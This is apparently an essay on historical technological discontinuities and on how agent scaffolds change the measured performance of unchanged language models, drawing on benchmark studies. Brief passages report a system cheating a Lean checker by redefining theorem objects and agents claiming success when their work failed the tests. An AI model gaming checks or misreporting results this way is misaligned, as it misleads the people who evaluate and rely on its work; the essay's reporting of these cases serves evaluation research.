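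AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses a version of the argument in which a machine must reach a minimum level in every skill before it can replace a person, and by then it far exceeds people in some of them. The page's objection is that a new technology can usually help the old one before replacing it. Drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. Some strengths can't be shared this way, and the page gives the example of a computer's speed, which doesn't help a human who still has to steer. A jump is therefore most likely in an attribute that the new technology can't share with the old one.

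The threshold does not explain all ten cases. Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics and a vast budget, and there were no earlier, weaker nuclear explosives to improve on. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted a weapon that gave up accuracy and payload for range. The Great Eastern, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, seems to have been built because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea.

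### Which measures jumped most

Records of ocean liners alone, or of airspeed alone, would have shown nothing unusual in 1919. The jump appears in a series that tracks performance on the task, whatever machine does it. This supports the idea that functional metrics can reveal jumps that are missing from measures of single technologies.

The rest of the study makes the idea look weaker. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they capture the purpose of the activity. A *feature* is a desirable quality that falls well short of the whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. A *performance proxy* roughly captures the purpose, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, and a *value proxy* also takes cost into account. The 16 features of products averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. The six performance proxies for products averaged 0.3. The three value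 proxies had none, although Grace notes that they were hard to measure and that jumps in them would have been easy to miss.

The metrics closest to what people wanted jumped least. Speed across the Atlantic is a narrow functional metric because it leaves out cost, comfort and safety. Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight ended in a crash landing, and for an ordinary traveller it was probably no improvement on a liner. Similarly, nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy per unit of weight but not clearly in destruction per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak.

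AI Impacts gives a reason to expect value for money to change more smoothly than features such as speed. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly change. The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that people see the threshold coming and can reach it by spending more. Speed records for crossing the Atlantic give it a little support. The record rose in much smaller steps in the Blue Riband years, when shipping lines cared about it, than in the later age of flight, when speed across the Atlantic was less of a goal.

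Two of the smooth series are broad measures of performance: telecommunications capacity (bandwidth times distance) from 1840 to 2015, and the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The chess trend was so regular that a point four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out. Both measures have a low entry threshold, so a new technology can appear in the data while it still performs poorly. Even a weak chess program gets a rating, and even a short, slow cable has some capacity.

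A jump in a functional metric therefore requires a strict minimum on one quality, a score based on a different quality, and a competing technology that improves quickly while it is still below the minimum. Ignoring which technology performs the task is not enough to make the metric jump.

### How common are jumps?

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read about each and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the 50 technologies.

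These are one person's impressions, mostly from encyclopedia articles, and Sempere suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. To compare his figure with AI Impacts' stricter category, he assumed that a full investigation would confirm a third of the big discontinuities. That leaves 4 technologies in 50, which he rounds to about 10%. He estimates that the chance of such a jump in a given year is around 1% for a technology that ever has one, and 0.1% for a technology picked at random. He also thinks the "robust" test excludes real jumps that are poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

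In the comments, a researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already investigated eight of the 50. Sempere had rated seven of those as plausibly big, and three had turned out to be large and robust. Three in seven is more than a third, but using it in Sempere's calculation gives about 5 in 50, which barely changes his estimate. The researcher's more important point was that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many technologies, and a broad field can easily contain one jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere then split his sample and found big discontinuities in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories, though 50 cases are too few to settle much.

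By his estimate, large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. The estimate is an average over all kinds of technology, so it is of little use for predicting a jump on a task where the threshold is known and a fast-improving competitor is just below it.

### Which line to extend

The size of every jump in the study depends on the trend line drawn through the earlier data. One commenter on Sempere's piece argued that, with enough archives and hindsight, one can find a smooth curve behind any upheaval. Sempere replied that if he had been explaining jumps away like that, his count of 12 in 50 would be too low.

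In telecommunications, the size of a jump depends heavily on the trend line chosen. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds that optical fibre was a 27-year jump if the earlier trend was exponential. If the trend was a double exponential, where the logarithm of performance itself grows exponentially, no jump reaches ten years. The researchers preferred the double exponential because it fitted better, although their stated practice is to use straight lines or exponentials and not to hunt for better curves. They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the curve. The data leave out late improvements to copper cable, and the best copper system of 1975 was probably within a factor of two of early fibre, which is about six years of exponential growth rather than 27. The page carries a 2023 notice that it contains uncorrected errors, which the group doesn't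 expect to change the conclusion.

*Historic trends in ship size*, which follows AI Impacts' usual method, counts 17 jumps of between ten and a hundred years' progress in two measures of the Royal Navy's largest warships. Four overlapping series on structure heights each have at least five jumps, often from the same buildings. Ships and structures account for at least 37 of the 88 jumps in the study, so the high average for product features rests on fewer independent cases than it seems.

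The warship jumps also disappear when the trend is fitted with a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The navy's ships then show no jump of more than ten years, and the Great Eastern's lead falls from about 400 years to 11 or 13. But that hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

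## How can a scaffold make an unchanged model do more?

A scaffold can change only what text goes into the model, what happens to the text that comes out, and how many times the model runs. The model's weights stay the same. On some tasks, these changes are enough to raise the model's score from 0% to over 90%, and on others they lower it.

### Tools

A scaffold can let a model download and run specialist software that the scaffold doesn't include. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a model had to predict the properties of chemical compounds from their names, a task that is easier if the model knows their molecular structures. The scaffold gave the model a terminal, a file editor and an internet connection, but no chemistry tools. The model installed a chemistry package, which failed to load because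 of a version conflict. It then installed Java and OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into structures, and ran OPSIN on the names.

They gave seven models six kinds of non-coding task, with and without this simple computer. With it, GPT-5's score rose from 87.8% to 97.9% in mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 59.3% to 72.0% in following instructions, where one task was to write three sentences with the same number of characters and no word in common. Counting characters is awkward for a model that reads tokens, but easy for a short program. But GPT-5's score fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine, and that of the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 46.0% to 32.5% in mathematics. The prompt for the computer runs also urged models to calculate with programs rather than in words, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the instructions.

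Access to information does little when the model already has it. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) sets 341 tasks in which a system must prove an advanced theorem in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of them with the relevant textbook passage, including the informal proof, and 200 without the passage.

### A limited context

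GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens at once. In one test built on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, the answer to each question is spread over several documents in a set of 1,000, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 alone scores zero because the documents don't fit.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) put the documents in a variable inside a Python session and show the model only basic facts about them, such as their length and a short opening excerpt. The model writes code to search the text and extract passages, which it can send to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, in a separate call. This system scored 91.3%, with no change in GPT-5's pretraining loss. However well the model reads, the score stays at zero until the documents fit in its context, and then jumps.

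A version without the separate calls still scored 88.0%, so most of the gain came from keeping the documents out of the prompt. Compaction, a more common method, shortens older text as Codex does. It scored 70.5%, but its summaries came from GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model.

Compaction works when the system can do without the details that are lost. In AutoformBench, the low-cost model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 79 tasks before its first compaction and 180 by the end, because compaction let it keep working (and spending) after its context had filled. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, all without compaction.

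### Feedback from a checker

On the 230 AutoformBench tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 6 (2.6%) when it had to answer in one request without tools. It proved 163 (70.9%) in a loop where it could test and revise its proofs. Arnal and colleagues removed the tools in turn on a sample of 72 tasks to find out which ones mattered.

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
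|---|---|---|
| All, in three runs | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No library search | 44 | 35 |
| No scratchpad for testing Lean code | 45 | 36 |
| No build of the whole project | 39 | 24 |
| Neither scratchpad nor build | 4 | 1 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

The scratchpad and the build both report errors from Lean, so each can partly make up for the loss of the other. Anyone who removed only one of them from GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that feedback hardly matters.

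Feedback can also make other tools much less useful. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with different combinations of tools on translating mathematics into Lean. Feedback from Lean added 32.3 percentage points on average. Search added 12.4 points without full feedback, but only 1.2 with it.

The feedback can help a model recover from mistakes even when it doesn't prevent them. In *ShannonProver* (2026), a system for proofs in cryptography, one tool gave the model more detail about the state of a proof. The model still made wrong first moves, and the main benefit was that it used far less of its budget recovering from them.

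### The arithmetic of long tasks

Cheaper recovery matters most when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and any error ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. Now suppose that a checker catches 80% of errors and the model retries each of those steps once. A step succeeds with probability

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.988,$$

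and the whole task with probability $0.988^{20} \approx 0.79$.

| Steps | No checking | Errors caught and retried once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 36% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 30% |

The gain would be less than 4 points on a benchmark of single steps, but 43 points on one of 20-step tasks. The number of steps at which success falls to 50% rises from about 13.5 to 57, slightly more than fourfold. If the time a human needs for a task is proportional to its number of steps, the time horizon doubles about twice. At METR's doubling time of 207 days, a scaffold that adds one retry would look like 14 months of progress in models.

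Real retries will usually do less than this. The calculation treats errors as random slips, but some steps fail because the model can't do them, and a second try at those is wasted. Checkers also reject good work. Let $p$ be the chance that a step succeeds, $c$ the share of errors that the checker catches and $f$ the share of correct steps that it wrongly rejects. If the model keeps whatever the retry produces, the chance of success becomes

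$$p + p(1-p)(c-f).$$

With $f = 0.1$ in the example, the 20-step task succeeds 71% of the time instead of 79%. When $c = f$, the checker is no better than chance, so retries cost money without raising the success rate. When $f$ is larger than $c$, retries lower the success rate.

### Repeated attempts

A scaffold can also run the whole task several times and choose a result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

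$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $k = 5$, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 83%. But the scaffold still has to find a correct answer among the five, and picking one at random brings the success rate back to 30%.

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p = 0.3$, a checker passes every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones, and the scaffold submits the first answer that passes. That answer is correct with probability $0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2) \approx 0.68$, and more attempts cannot raise the success rate above this. Hard tasks need a much stricter checker. At $p = 0.01$, the same checker caps the success rate at about 5%, and raising that limit to 90% would require a checker that passes only about one in 900 wrong answers.

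Lean is among the most reliable checkers, but a system can still cheat by redefining the objects in a theorem to make the proof trivial. To catch this, Arnal and colleagues insert each submission into a fresh copy of the task and compare the submission's statements with the originals.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often badly wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 60% of the 72 tasks in each of its three runs. If it had a 60% chance on every task, it should have solved about 67 of them at least once. It solved 45, because it could do most tasks either nearly always or nearly never. The result was the same in all three runs for 69 of the 72 tasks. An evaluator therefore has to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results.

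When a model almost never solves a task, revising a failed attempt works better than starting again. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Twenty independent attempts per problem solved only around 5% of the problems. The largest improvement came from showing the model its last attempt with error messages from Lean, a proof checker. The model's own notes gave the second-largest improvement, and search gave the smallest. With all three, up to 50 rounds, and a larger allowance for thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 54.7% of the full benchmark.

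The prover in *OProver* (2026) also scored lower on the Putnam problems when it had to stop after one round of 32 candidates. The smaller version's score fell from 9.0% to 5.7%, though stopping early also uses less computation, which may explain part of the drop.

### Division of work

A model can fail a task even when the text fits in its context. One test in *Recursive Language Models* requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 both alone and with compaction, since a summary drops the entries the model needs to compare. It scored 43.9 when the scaffold stored the text in a Python variable that the model could access through code. The score rose to 58.0 when that code could also pass small pieces to separate model calls, and to 76.0 when those calls could make further calls, up to three levels deep.

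A scaffold can also call the model several times on the same problem, then use further calls to merge the results. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested this with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, which solved about 31% of a set of competition problems alone. In their largest version, 64 calls each wrote a solution, and another 21 merged them four at a time until one was left. This solved 43.6% of the problems without a checker. They also tried a stronger model trained to write Olympiad proofs. Merging clearly beat a single call when it used 40 calls, but not when it used 5 to 7. They had left out the hardest problems, for which most of the proofs to merge would have been wrong.

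### Easy steps, hard whole

Gai and colleagues prove that, in one setting, a model can't learn to do all this by itself, even though it can do every step.

Their example is deciding whether any route leads from point $s$ to point $t$ on a map of $N$ points joined by one-way roads. Inside the scaffold, the model only has to determine whether a road runs from one given point to another, which is like looking up an entry in a table. The scaffold keeps a list of points reached so far, queries the model about roads leading out of them, adds any new points and repeats until it finds no more. It needs at most $N^2$ lookups, or a million for a map of 1,000 points.

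Without the scaffold, the model receives the whole map and has to answer directly. Under the theorem, no model can do this correctly for every map if it has a fixed number of layers, a size that grows at most polynomially with the input, and standard limits on numerical precision. This holds even if the model writes out some reasoning first, as long as the number of tokens is at most proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. A map of 1,000 points takes about a million bits to write down, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the model gets some fixed multiple of 20 tokens.

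The proof also rests on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. Fixed-depth circuits can compute anything such a network can, and the problems they can solve form a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in another class, $\mathsf{NL}$. The conjecture is that $\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$, meaning that fixed-depth circuits can't solve every problem in $\mathsf{NL}$. A little written reasoning doesn't help, because there are few enough short texts for a slightly deeper circuit to check them all at once.

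The theorem doesn't cover current reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. It also concerns the worst case, and a model might do well on most maps that people care about. So the theorem explains how a very simple loop can add computing power, but not how much of any measured gain comes from that added power.

Experiments by Gai and colleagues support the idea that longer reasoning can replace a scaffold. They trained small networks on 20-step arithmetic problems, varying how many of the first steps each network wrote out before answering. Networks that wrote few steps did far worse alone than in a scaffold that drew 16 candidates for each step and kept a correct one. Those that wrote 19 or 20 steps did as well alone as in the scaffold. However, the scaffold's checker had access to the correct solution, so some of the scaffold's advantage came from information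 that the network didn't have.

They also trained models to imitate records of a scaffold's runs. On bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, models the same size as the scaffold's own model stayed below the scaffold's accuracy whatever data they were trained on. Larger models came closer and sometimes matched it. On the competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B levelled off near 36% after this training, while a 4-billion-parameter model exceeded the scaffold's 43.6%.

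### When a scaffold does harm

Weak feedback can be worse than none if it leads the model to stop too early. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that trained a classifier, tested it on the training data, scored 94.2% and moved on, although that score reveals little about performance on new data. In another example, an agent fixed a bug and committed the change, as programmers normally do. The scaffold collected only uncommitted changes, so it submitted an empty patch and the agent failed.

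A scaffold can also impose a way of working that doesn't suit the problem. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's scaffold raised GPT-5.2's overall score on a set of long reasoning problems from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints on how to split up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0%. In the Lean translation experiments, having a separate program write first drafts sometimes interfered with GPT-5.2's own repairs.

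Losing context also does harm. When Requena and colleagues showed the model only its latest failed attempt, it tended to repeat earlier mistakes.

The same scaffold can suit one model and not another. Extra levels of calls helped GPT-5 but on average hurt Qwen3-Coder, which made more syntax errors and passed them on at every level. With the theorem-proving agent, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models, though all of them had proved about equally few without it. Bad imports, often from outdated versions of Lean's library, caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 0.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. A better prompt or an automatic import check might have removed much of that gap, so the result is weak evidence of a difference in mathematical ability.

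### What an average score hides

Hao and colleagues also compared five agents on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. All five used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but they had different prompts, workflows and tools. The best agent solved 147 problems (49%), and the others solved between 102 and 119 (34% to 40%).

The agent with the best score missed 37 problems that at least one of the others solved. At least one of the five agents solved 184 problems (61%), but all five solved only 52. An average score doesn't show which problems an agent solved, so two agents with 40% each could have solved the same 120 problems or completely different ones. To solve all 184 by combining the agents, a user would need a reliable way to pick the right patch for each problem.

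Some of the disagreement is probably luck, because the comparison doesn't include repeated runs of the same agent. To take an extreme case, an agent with a 40% chance of solving each problem would solve 92% of them at least once in five runs with the same scaffold.

Newer models may also depend less on the choice of scaffold. Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on all 341 AutoformBench tasks in both their own scaffold and Claude Code, and the outcome was the same on 308. The model solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code and 13 only in their scaffold. In 18 of those 20, it took the same mathematical approach in both scaffolds, but the run in their scaffold stopped before the proof was complete.

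## How much does changing the scaffold change the result?

Researchers who run the same model in different scaffolds get widely varying estimates of how much the scaffold matters. In one experiment on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches and file reading, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 28 percentage points. In another, on a set of 642 coding tasks, it moved the scores of two of the three models by less than 2 points. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the scaffolds, models and tasks the experiments compared.

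### Large effects on success

Much of the evidence for large effects comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public set of results that records both accuracy and cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, chose nine models and nine benchmarks, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold. They therefore ran the tests themselves, making 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a cost of about \$40,000.

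Most of the benchmarks were run with a specialist scaffold, built for that kind of task. Three were also run with a generalist scaffold, which used the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. The specialist was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, analysed HAL results for 18 models and found that the ranking of models often depends on the scaffold. On GAIA, they compared the rankings in the generalist scaffold with those in a specialist one, Open Deep Research. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was 0.17. This means about 58% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The estimate is rough, because two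 unrelated rankings of 18 models would have a τ at least that far from zero about a third of the time. The GAIA ranking clearly changes with the scaffold, but these data can't show precisely how much.

They also compared how much of the variation in scores the model and the scaffold each explain. Their starting regression, which predicts a score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, had an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model.

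This comparison favours scaffolds, though. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that 11 of HAL's 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark. The regression can therefore fit each of those scaffolds to its own benchmark, but it has to use a single number for each model's performance across all benchmarks. It also holds cost fixed, even though price is one of the differences between strong and weak models.

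Hardy and colleagues fitted a fuller statistical model to 29,923 attempts from HAL. They estimate that success varies about as much between scaffolds (a standard deviation of 0.79 in log-odds) as between models (0.78). For a task that the average system solves half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise the chance of success to 69%. But the 95% interval for the scaffold figure runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so either the model or the scaffold could matter more. Scaffolds also differed in which tasks they helped with, probably more than models did (estimated probability 84%).

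HAL's scaffolds came from different groups with different aims, which makes their effects hard to explain. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) designed an experiment to isolate the scaffold's effect and preregistered the hypotheses. Five models each attempted 139 GAIA questions three times in each of three scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and observations. The planner-actor-rater scaffold uses separate calls to plan, carry out and review the work. The planner-then-executor scaffold has the model write a complete plan before it uses any tools. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. All runs had the models' reasoning mode off.

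The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

| Model | Easier questions, crashes excluded | Harder questions, crashes counted as wrong | Harder questions, crashes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

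The crashes came from a fault in handling Anthropic's web-fetching tool, and they affected Claude models mostly in the two scaffolds with a planner. If crashed runs count as wrong, the gap for Opus on the harder questions is 14 points, with a 95% interval of 6 to 22. Leaving them out gives a gap of 28 points, but this assumes they would have gone as well as the other runs. Questions that need web pages may be harder than average, so the true gap could well lie in between.

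The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about equally from both scaffolds with a planner (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds), so the search tool they shared may explain much of its gap. The number of tool calls is consistent with this, since clicking through a browser takes more steps than searching. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 calls, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor.

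Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the three Claude models fit this prediction, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from weakest to strongest. But Opus already answered 83% of those questions correctly in ReAct, so a better scaffold had little room to improve its score. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of any model, which contradicted the prediction. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had the smallest gap, so general capability did not reliably predict how much the scaffold mattered.

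The smallest gaps in the table may be entirely noise. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst scores from three scaffolds, so it will nearly always be above zero even if the scaffolds are equally good. With a standard error of 3 points on each score, three equally good scaffolds would show an average gap of about 5 points, close to GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6.

### Small effects on success

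Critics have suspected that METR's time horizons are too low because METR uses its own simple scaffolds rather than commercial coding agents. In February 2026 METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. The run budget was 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

METR resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Codex is worse, but the difference is not statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

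These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold comes out ahead, so noisy estimates could hide a moderate difference between the scaffolds. But the percentages make it unlikely that METR is missing a large gain for these two models on its tasks. Its earlier trials with other Claude and OpenAI models didn't find a major improvement either.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They first repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, many of which had unclear instructions or faulty grading. They then ran three open-weight models on the remaining 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Each pairing of model and scaffold had one counted attempt per task, lasting up to 50 minutes, for a total of 5,778 attempts. The mini-swe-agent scaffold offers only a terminal and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add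 tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Of the six differences between scaffolds for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only the 1.7-percentage-point difference between Pi and OpenCode for Kimi K3 was statistically significant. Inkling's solve rate was 7.5 percentage points lower in Pi than in OpenCode (95% interval, 4.7 to 10.2).

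High scores make the effect of changing scaffolds look smaller than it is. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve nearly every task in every scaffold, so their scores can't rise much. Switching Kimi K3 from Pi to OpenCode cut its failures from 4.0% to 2.3% of tasks, a reduction of about two-fifths. On a harder benchmark, the same proportional reduction might have raised the score by many more points.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences, but with much less data. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds, with one attempt of up to 15 minutes per task. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The 95% interval for that 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points. For Qwen, the interval for Goose compared with OpenCode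 runs from 12 points worse to 8 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 5 or 10 points.

Scaffolds with similar pass rates can also fail in different ways. With both models, Goose runs often ended when the model gave up, while OpenHands runs more often ended with the model claiming success when its work failed the tests. This difference matters to a user who has to check the work.

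Small samples can exaggerate effects as well as hide them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. It reports a swing of 27 points, or four tasks, between scaffolds for GPT-4o. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold without changing anything, its score rose from 73% to 87%.

### What the new scaffold replaces

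How much a new scaffold improves results depends heavily on the scaffold it replaces. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in SEAL, a standard scaffold. On METR's tasks, the same model did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct. The tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but METR also set a demanding baseline by comparing each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model best. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

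Gundlach and colleagues measured most of their effects against HAL's generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They warn that their results depend on this baseline, and that other scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. GPT-5's rise from zero to 91.3% on document sets too large for its context is an extreme case, because the baseline in that comparison couldn't show the model the documents.

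The coding scaffolds in the experiments with small effects, by contrast, all let the model read files, run commands and see error messages. When every scaffold provides what the task requires, differences in prompts and tools seem to matter much less. The same pattern appeared in AutoformBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol needed feedback from the proof checker, but either of the two sources of feedback was enough.

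Specialist scaffolds add knowledge about a particular kind of task. That can be useful, for instance when a company has thousands of similar jobs, but it can also fit the scaffold to the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included examples from the test, and they dropped it from their analysis. Subtler fitting is harder to detect, so a specialist scaffold's lead on the benchmark it was built for is weak evidence that it would help with other work.

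The match between model and scaffold matters too. In HAL's web-browsing tests, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. METR tested the Codex scaffold with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might use it better. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon, but the gain could still be sizeable.

METR's tasks have no user, while people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end and submitted a poor solution, when a user might have told it to try something else. METR's result is good evidence about autonomous work on its tasks, but it doesn't show which scaffold is best for a programmer to work with.

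### Costs vary more, but by how much?

Scaffolds that solve similar numbers of tasks can differ widely in cost. The largest published ratios need some care, however.

Gundlach and colleagues report that switching from a generalist to a specialist scaffold can cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100 in the strongest cases. They compare this with the price of AI at a fixed level of performance, which falls about tenfold a year, so the saving equals roughly two years of progress. But their charts show the best accuracy that any model reached at each cost with each scaffold, so two points at the same accuracy can belong to different models. A cheap model in a specialist scaffold may match an expensive one in the generalist scaffold, which saves the user money but doesn't measure the scaffold's effect on a fixed model.

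With the model held fixed, Kapoor and colleagues found that the generalist scaffold was less accurate than the specialist but cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. They also compared two web-browsing systems whose accuracy differed by two points. Running the benchmark cost \$171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct and \$1,577, about nine times as much, with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so we don't know how much of the cost difference came from the scaffold.

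Vats and Golev held the model fixed and found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task across scaffolds. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens in Goose, 841,000 in OpenHands and 1.15 million in OpenCode. The average number of turns was similar in all three, between 18 and 26.

Goose's token count, about 13,500 per attempt or 750 per turn, looks too low to be comparable. A scaffold normally resends the whole prompt at every turn, and 750 tokens would hardly cover the instructions. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different kind of log, and they list token accounting as one likely source of the gap. Their totals for OpenCode and OpenHands also include cached text, for which providers usually charge much less, so using forty times as many tokens does not necessarily cost forty times as much.

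OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens in the same format, so comparing them is more reliable. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

Other comparisons with a fixed model give similar ratios. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. In Starace's experiment, Gemini's correct answers to the harder questions cost \$0.23 each in the planner-then-executor scaffold and \$0.41 in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. The cheaper scaffold was also more accurate, at 86% against 75%.

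There is good evidence that switching between capable scaffolds can change the same model's result by up to about twofold. Differences of 40-fold or 100-fold may occur, but the published examples don't establish that the scaffold alone caused them.

### Why shares of variance disagree

Dan and colleagues also attributed 31.7% of the variation in their results to the task, 2.65% to the model, 0.29% to the scaffold and 0.36% to the interaction between model and scaffold. The other 65% is run-to-run variation that none of these explains. These shares seem to directly contradict the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that scaffolds explain more than models.

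The number is so small partly because it describes single attempts, each of which either passes or fails. Most of the variation at that level comes from the difficulty of the task and from luck. For comparing systems, the relevant total contains only the variation due to the model ($V_M$), the scaffold ($V_S$) and their interaction ($V_{MS}$). The scaffold's share of that total is

$$\frac{V_S}{V_M+V_S+V_{MS}} = \frac{0.29}{2.65+0.29+0.36} \approx 9\%.$$

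The scaffold explains 9% of the variation when the total includes only the model (80%), the scaffold, and the interaction between them (11%). When the total also includes other sources of variation in the same experiment, the scaffold's share is 0.3%.

The shares also depend on which models are included. Readers can recalculate them without Inkling, the weakest of the three models, using the nine pass rates in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 table.

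| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | 33% | 17% | 50% |

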